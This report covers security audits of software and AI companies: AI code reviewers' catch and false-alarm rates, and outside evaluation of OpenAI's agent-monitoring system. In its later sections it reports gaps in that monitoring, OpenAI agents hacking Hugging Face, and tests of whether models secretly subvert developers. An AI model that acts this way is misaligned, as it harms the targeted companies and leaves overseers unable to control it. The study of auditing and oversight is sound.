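An administrator can revoke an Oversight document so that recipients can no longer open it. In two of Oversight's modes, the program was supposed to check a central server for revocations. If it could not reach the server, it relied on information stored on the recipient's computer. If that information was older than the revocation, the document would still open.

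A program that carries on like this when a check is unavailable *fails open*. Boggan changed the stricter mode to fail closed, so it now refuses to open the document until it reaches the server. The other mode accepts stored information for up to 24 hours, unless the administrator sets a different limit. Suppose a laptop last contacts the server at 9:00 on Monday and then goes offline, and the administrator revokes a document at noon:

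| Version | What happens on the laptop after noon |
|---|---|
| Before the fix | The document still opens |
| Strict mode after the fix | The document does not open |
| Mode with stored information after the fix | The document opens until 9:00 on Tuesday |

Failing closed also means that if the server breaks down, nobody can open anything in strict mode, including people who are authorized. Boggan argues that a wrong refusal always does less harm than a wrong permission. That is reasonable for confidential documents that can wait, but a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's allergy record may do more harm than one who reads a revoked file. A hospital might prefer to allow emergency access and review every use afterwards.

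Boggan writes that in all nine defects, the code met an error and continued. This describes the revocation defect well but not the defect in the log proof, where no error occurred. The program never checked whether the entry belonged to the file, so a rule to stop on errors would not have helped.

### Why the review was only partly independent

Boggan ordered the review, made the fixes and wrote the account of it. He says the model produced the findings and he supplied the "editorial judgment". He has been open about embarrassing mistakes, but no outsider set the scope or retested the fixes.

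Codex may also have reviewed its own work. Boggan's *Oversight Protocol* lists Codex and Anthropic's Claude as co-authors of the project. But Codex may be credited only for the review, since the project's blog names only Claude as co-author (Oversight, 2026).

Still, the review found mistakes that Boggan had overlooked. He admits that he knew to watch for several of them but had got used to them in his own code. A model can find such mistakes even if the author controls the review, but it can't stop him from narrowing the scope or leaving out a finding.

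The review did not find every defect. In Oversight's *A Year of Hardening*, from the end of May, Boggan describes more code that failed open. A server could store a record even if it had failed to write the matching log entry, and a restarted log silently skipped damaged lines. According to the June changelog, Oversight (2026), the Rust version had a function to check whether a document could be opened in a particular jurisdiction. The function passed its tests, but the code that opened documents never called it. Boggan had written about a Rust version ten days before the April review, so Codex may have missed this gap, though he doesn't say when it arose.

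### Catch rates on known defects

An ordinary audit can't show how many defects the auditor missed, because nobody has a complete list. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *CyberDual* by testing AI reviewers on code with known defects. The code came from 14 open-source C and C++ libraries, including the download tool curl. Six AI models had planted the defects, one memory error in each of 1,088 cases. Each case had a hidden test program that crashed the defective code but not the original.

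Three of the same models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, also reviewed every case. They could read, run and edit the code but could not access the web. The researchers told them that most changes were safe and asked them to repair any exploitable memory error. The researchers then ran the hidden program on the code each reviewer left, and a crash meant that the reviewer had missed the defect.

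In some cases the reviewer saw a single change, and in others a history of 50 to 199 changes:

| Reviewer | Caught, all cases | Missed, single changes | Missed, long histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 85% | 8% | 24% |
| Opus 4.8 | 88% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% | 3% | 19% |

The long histories contained different defects, which may explain part of the gap, but the amount of material also matters. On 143 of these cases, Sonnet 5 caught 80% of the defects with the full history and 90% without the unrelated changes.

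Reviewers got credit for catching a defect only if they repaired the right place. In 79 of its 100 misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but edited the wrong code. A project that discards every rejected change would have been safe in those 79 cases. However, in about nine out of ten of them, GPT-6-Sol's report never mentioned the defective code, so the model had apparently rejected the change for some other reason. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers reject harmless changes, which matters because a reviewer that rejected everything would let no defects through but would be useless.

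The study covers only memory errors, so it doesn't show how well these models find missing log entries or missing permission checks. The ranking may not hold for other code. On 106 further cases from the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, Sonnet 5 caught 93 defects and GPT-6-Sol caught 85.

### Reading the code and running it

Reviewers that ran the code generally did better. In one group of single changes, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the defects when it only read the code and 94% when it also built or ran something. Writing a new test was an even better sign that a reviewer would catch the defect. Sonnet 5 wrote its own test input in 73% of the reviews where it caught the defect, compared with 40% of those where it missed it.

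Running the project's existing tests did not help. In one case from xz, a compression library, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 tests and about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing with no failures. It approved the change without opening the commits that contained the defect. The passing results may have contributed to the approval.

These figures don't prove that running code improves reviews, because a reviewer that already suspects a particular line is more likely to write a test for it. The researchers could have settled this by requiring tests in half of the reviews, chosen at random.

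Models missed some defects simply because they never displayed any of the defective lines. In the long histories, this was true of 38% of Sonnet 5's misses, 36% of GPT-6-Sol's and 11% of Opus 4.8's, so Opus 4.8 had usually read the defective code and approved it anyway. A project can detect when a reviewer hasn't displayed the relevant code by comparing the reviewer's record of opened files with the list of changed lines.

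### False alarms and the limits of rereading

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. An AI model wrote short Python functions from specifications. In the main experiment, 110 functions passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, and another 150 passed both. An auditor model then read the functions without seeing the hidden tests. *Recall* is the share of defective functions that it flagged in at least one reading.

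A single reading by a model from a different company had a recall of only 10.7%. More readings and more models found more defects, usually with more false alarms:

| Method | Recall | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight readings by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Four readings by a model set to reason at length | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Twenty readings by models of three families | 48.2% | 36.0% |

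Suppose a company applies the last method to 1,000 functions, of which 100 are defective, roughly the proportion in Dong's experiment. The models flag 48 defective functions and 324 correct ones, so someone has to examine 372 functions to find the 48. The models miss the other 52 defective functions. Eight readings by one model flag 174 functions, of which 30 are defective.

Recall also depends on which complaints count. Dong normally counted a function as flagged only if the auditor considered a problem serious enough to block it. Eight readings by an older Claude model had a recall of 3.6% under that rule and flagged 3.3% of the correct functions. When any complaint counted, the same readings had a recall of 59.1% and flagged 34.0% of the correct functions.

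Many of the missed defects may reflect gaps in the specification rather than mistakes by the auditor. Suppose a specification requires a function to return the largest number in a list but doesn't mention empty lists. A function that reports an error for an empty list will fail a hidden test that requires zero. Two AI models judged that 44 of the 57 defects missed by all three families involved behaviour that the specification didn't define. This is weak evidence because one of the two models had also run the study and no human checked their judgments.

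Dong's results are consistent with the much higher catch rates in CyberDual. The CyberDual reviewers could run code and were looking for one kind of error that crashes a program, while Dong's auditors read functions whose defects had already got past a set of tests. Dong worked alone and used small programs, so the exact figures may not apply to a large codebase.

### People who check the candidates

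Sorting false alarms from real defects takes people a lot of time. Two firms have described this work on cryptographic code. Both sell audits, and one also sells an AI audit tool, so they benefit if readers conclude that AI finds real bugs and that experts are still necessary.

zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven confirmed defects in CIRCL, a library of experimental cryptography from the internet company Cloudflare. The firm's staff validated each one, checked whether anyone could exploit it, and handled the report to Cloudflare. One defect lay in a proof that two pairs of numbers have the same hidden relationship. The program ignored minus signs when it calculated a digest, so 3 and −3 gave the same result. Another step raised the number to a power, and an even power also removes the sign, since 3² and (−3)² are both 9. As a result, the program would accept at least half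 of all valid proofs for a second claim that was false. Each step looks harmless on its own, and a reviewer has to consider both to see the problem.

The models were poor at judging severity. Their ratings matched Cloudflare's for two of the seven defects, were higher for four and lower for one. The underrated defect was in a function that verified several signatures together. The method requires the signed messages to be all different, but the function did not check this. The model identified the omission but treated the check as the calling program's responsibility. Cloudflare rated the defect high and added the check to the library. Cloudflare's ratings are an imperfect standard because they reflect the danger to its own services, and other companies may use the library differently.

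zkSecurity has also scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over a thousand candidates. It says that checking them is now its biggest bottleneck. Until someone does, the total says little about how many defects those projects have.

Least Authority spent seven weeks using AI models to audit software for Zcash, a cryptocurrency. The models collected leads for two to three weeks, and the last three weeks went to sorting the leads and writing reports. The auditors looked for earlier reports of each problem, tried to reproduce it, and reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed 47 issues, six of them high severity, and rejected many duplicates and false positives. They don't say how many leads they rejected, so readers can't calculate the false alarm rate.

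GitHub's security researchers also check every candidate themselves. Stöckli told Help Net Security that each report includes a demonstration of the defect, and that researchers usually send it from their own accounts so that developers can ask them questions. GitHub tries to weed out false alarms itself instead of leaving that work to volunteers. Stöckli believes this helps explain why developers fix 95% of the reported defects. That figure doesn't measure the models' accuracy, because it excludes the candidates that researchers discarded before reporting.

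### When a second model adds an independent view

A second model is useful as a reviewer if it catches what the first one missed. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the defects in CyberDual but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 had missed. Adding it still reduced the share of missed defects from 14% with Sonnet 5 alone to about 4%.

Yang and colleagues measured how much reviewers' misses overlapped using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two reviewers share only as many misses as chance would produce and 1 when they miss exactly the same defects. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both from Anthropic, scored 0.69 on one group of single changes, so a project that used both would have gained little from the second model on those changes. In the long histories, no pair scored above 0.24, so even a second model from the same company caught many of the first one's misses.

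All three reviewers missed the same 28 of the 1,088 defects. If their misses had been independent within each group of cases, they would have shared only about four. Some defects may be hard for any reviewer to find, which could explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a project that multiplied the three miss rates would greatly overestimate its safety.

Choosing an auditing model from another company is sensible, but that model won't necessarily judge the code differently. Dong compared auditors from the same company as the code's author with auditors from another company, but the models also used different settings, so the experiment can't show whether independence from the author made the difference. At zkSecurity, Claude found most of the defects and GPT mostly confirmed them, but the roles reversed after new versions of both models came out. A project might therefore need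 to retest its chosen pair of models within months.

A second model that only checks the first model's findings can remove false alarms but can't find defects the first model missed. To find more defects, it has to search the code itself, ideally before it is given the first model's results. It also needs more than the first model's description of the system, because two models that receive the same incomplete list of threats may both skip the same part of the program.

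Sometimes an ordinary program complements a model better than another model does. In a separate experiment, Dong compared a model against a program that ran fixed checks on small scientific reports. The fixed checks flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed with their source files, but none of the 25 in which someone had written the same false number everywhere. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct. Eight of those 12 flags were justified, because Dong had made mistakes in preparing the reports.

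A company can test a second model as a reviewer on its own code before relying on it. It would collect defects that the first model missed and people later found, mix them with harmless changes, and count how many of each the second model flagged. If the second model flagged 60% of the defects and 5% of the harmless changes, it would probably be worth using. If it flagged 60% of both, it would be no better than choosing changes at random.

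## Who controls an audit inside an AI company

GlobaLeaks and Oversight publish their source code, so anyone can have a human expert or an AI model audit it. AI companies keep most of their internal software secret, so an outside auditor usually needs the company's permission. The company can set conditions on who does the audit, what they see and what they publish.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers examine the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. One came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the other from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. The review was a pilot for *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders work inside a company and use its internal systems.

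### The terms of the pilot

A monitoring system of this kind is supposed to notice when an agent does something its developers did not intend. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the conditions of the review:

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Dates | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Reviewers | One from METR and one from Redwood Research |
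| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
| Working conditions | Accompanied on site, using OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises |
| Full report | 61 pages, for OpenAI |
| Public report | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information |
| Retest | None before publication |

The reviewers found gaps in the monitoring system, and OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood Research had not verified the patches when they published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. Until someone verifies them, the public can rely only on OpenAI's claim that the patches work.

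The access was good by the standards of earlier audits. NASA, for example, never received the code of the chip that monitored Toyota's engine computer. Two people worked for three weeks, and those six person-weeks match the average for the smart-contract audits described earlier.

The reviewers tested the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. By the time the public read the summary, the version it described was three months old. The newer version may have fewer or different gaps.

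### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI can act on the 61 pages, so the review may well have made its systems safer, but outsiders learned much less. Suppose the supplier of the hospital program announced that reviewers had found gaps in the audit log and that the gaps were now closed. The hospital would not know whether the log had missed exports for an afternoon or for five years, so it could not decide which old investigations to reopen.

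METR and Redwood Research said they designed the pilot to show what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. It is fair to judge the pilot mainly on that aim. They also said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Under the pilot's terms, reviewers could not independently tell readers about redactions, though reviewers in some previous evaluations could. This restriction is hard to defend even in a trial of access, since readers can't tell whether a passage is vague because there was little to report or because OpenAI removed the details.

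The same two organisations had better terms for another investigation that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can use that statement to judge how far to rely on the rest of the report, and it reveals nothing secret.

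A company can also influence a report without redacting it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that their wish not to deter AI companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers can't tell when wording was softened before publication, as they can when a line is blacked out. Developers of open-source projects also negotiate over wording, as OSTIF's mediation shows, but readers of those reports can check the code themselves.

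### The argument over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

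Both companies described milder terms to Reuters than those of the pilot. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text, but that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

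The companies' main worry is that an evaluator who has worked inside one AI company could take its secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two AI companies at once. Security is also a reason to delay publishing the details of an unfixed gap, as in Swiss Post's access agreement. In the Swiss case, though, outsiders could at least read the voting code.

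These concerns are real, but the information a company wants to protect may be what the audit needs to examine. Suppose a company has found a cheaper way to train its agents, and the method also teaches them to hide mistakes. The details would be both a trade secret and the evaluator's most important evidence. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

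On 18 September, evaluators and other researchers set out their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have since signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Under these terms, evaluators would have full editorial control, the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, and the right to speak directly to the company's board. The company could not punish them for an unflattering conclusion, for example by suing them or cutting off their funding.

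The letter does accept redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, as long as the process has a time limit. Both sides therefore agree that some material should stay out of public reports, at least for a while, but they disagree about who decides. If the company decides, it can call an embarrassing fact confidential and nobody outside can check, whereas an evaluator may publish something that seems harmless to her but is valuable to a competitor.

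To narrow the disagreement, the evaluator could publish the number of redactions and say whether each one affects her conclusions, and someone other than the company's managers could read the complete report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

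### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Subject | A limit on the work |
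|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff its team may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | The assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
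| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements give them much less. She says only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can check this objection against the published terms.

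OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The limits on conversations are probably more serious than they look. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who doubts a safeguard may not want her managers to know she raised the issue. Von Arx argues that employees show evaluators what they have missed, and the vote-counting case supports her. California learned that no version of GEMS logged deletions when one of the manufacturer's managers said so at a public hearing.

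According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms, Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the system's records. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours while still letting Apollo warn readers. It would work less well if employees were afraid to tell Apollo about such problems.

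There is some reason to think employees may be afraid. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may be more cautious either way.

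As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. An evaluator could find that a safeguard works well in every test and never learn whether staff switch it off when they are in a hurry.

METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one agreed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Within the agreed scope, METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments. It accepted a smaller assessment rather than none, which is sensible for one evaluator, but companies have little reason to offer more if every evaluator does the same.

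### Four levels of assurance

The words "independent audit" can describe both a week of testing and a year of unrestricted access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much an audit of an AI company can establish:

| Level | Evidence | Confidence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides, as in the best current practice | Conclusions mainly about a particular system |
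| AAL-2 | More internal information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions that also cover risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | More than AAL-2, but deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something | The auditor can rule out deception that would change the result |

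Suppose a company claims that its monitoring system covers every agent it runs. At AAL-1, the auditor might choose agents from a list supplied by the company and check that the system detects what they do. At AAL-2, she could compare the list with internal records and interview the people who start the agents. At AAL-4, she would have to establish that no agents run on computers missing from those records. The records alone can't show this, just as a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody entered.

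Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable. They recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no audit can currently rule out that an AI company has seriously misled its auditors.

The pilot at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into one level because the reviewers could read internal code, which goes beyond relying on the company's statements, but examined only one system, not the whole company. A single number can't show that an audit is strong in one respect and weak in another.

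Under the proposal, auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. For example, a verdict on the July version of a monitoring system would no longer count once the company had rebuilt the system. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summarised or redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators received the full text. This would give the public less than the open letter calls for, although Miles Brundage signed that letter too.

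Several people who work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations would get more work if companies adopted its levels. That is no reason to reject the levels, but evaluators should not be the only people who decide how much auditing is enough.

A more basic objection is that auditors don't yet know how to measure what matters most. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. GEMS was much easier to audit because anyone could delete a deck and look for the deletion in the log.

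Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to start by making the claims precise enough that an evaluator can try to disprove them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this approach. One claim Apollo will test is that no model has attempted to subvert its developers during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim. Confirming it is harder, because the evaluators would have to rule out every attempt, including any the monitoring system missed.

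### Cost, supply and conflicts of interest

Audits of this depth need many skilled people. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if they all work full time. The largest AI companies can afford such an audit, but a small developer may not be able to.

Keeping an audit team small limits how much people can check. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident over three visits, with six days on site in total, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. With more time or a larger team, people could have checked more of it.

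Qualified auditors are also scarce. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Those companies' former employees are the most obvious recruits, but they may hold shares in their old employer or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. This would make auditors more independent but would initially reduce their number. A rule against working at two AI companies at once would reduce the supply further.

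The companies also choose their evaluators, as they do in most of the code audits described earlier. Anthropic announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The open letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company they examine, so whether Faculty qualifies depends on what else Accenture does for Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which sounds more like consulting than auditing.

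Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, because nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators. If the audited company pays, an auditor may fear losing the next contract over a harsh report. The open letter calls for funding that would continue after unflattering findings and for a ban on payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

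Secure funding would not remove the whole conflict, because an evaluator also needs access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The best evidence is that METR and Redwood Research openly said concern about future invitations to evaluators had influenced their editing. A bank's auditor has less reason to worry about this, since the law requires the bank to have an auditor.

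### What laws and the White House accord require

Illinois has passed such a requirement for AI in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The revenue threshold partly answers the objection about cost because it exempts small companies.

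An auditor could check a company's compliance mostly from documents and interviews, much as an accountant does for a SOC 2 report. MINT Research's account of the law mentions no duty to examine source code or retest repairs. It does mention publication, but the OpenAI pilot also produced a published summary, and its readers couldn't tell what OpenAI had removed. How much readers learn from the Illinois summaries will depend largely on how detailed they have to be.

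As MINT Research notes, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make sure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. A company and its evaluator may have very different ideas of what counts as adequate.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reports that it does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore keep its source code closed, skip the retest and publish nothing about its auditor's findings without breaking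 the accord. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and they probably meet this loose standard.

A lawsuit can also force a company to show outsiders its records and code, even if it objects to the reviewers. Michael Barr's team was able to study Toyota's software for 18 months this way. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes far enough, the state's experts may see material that OpenAI has not offered to its chosen evaluators. But they would see it only after the harm had occurred, and a confidentiality order could keep much of it from the public, as happened with Toyota's code.
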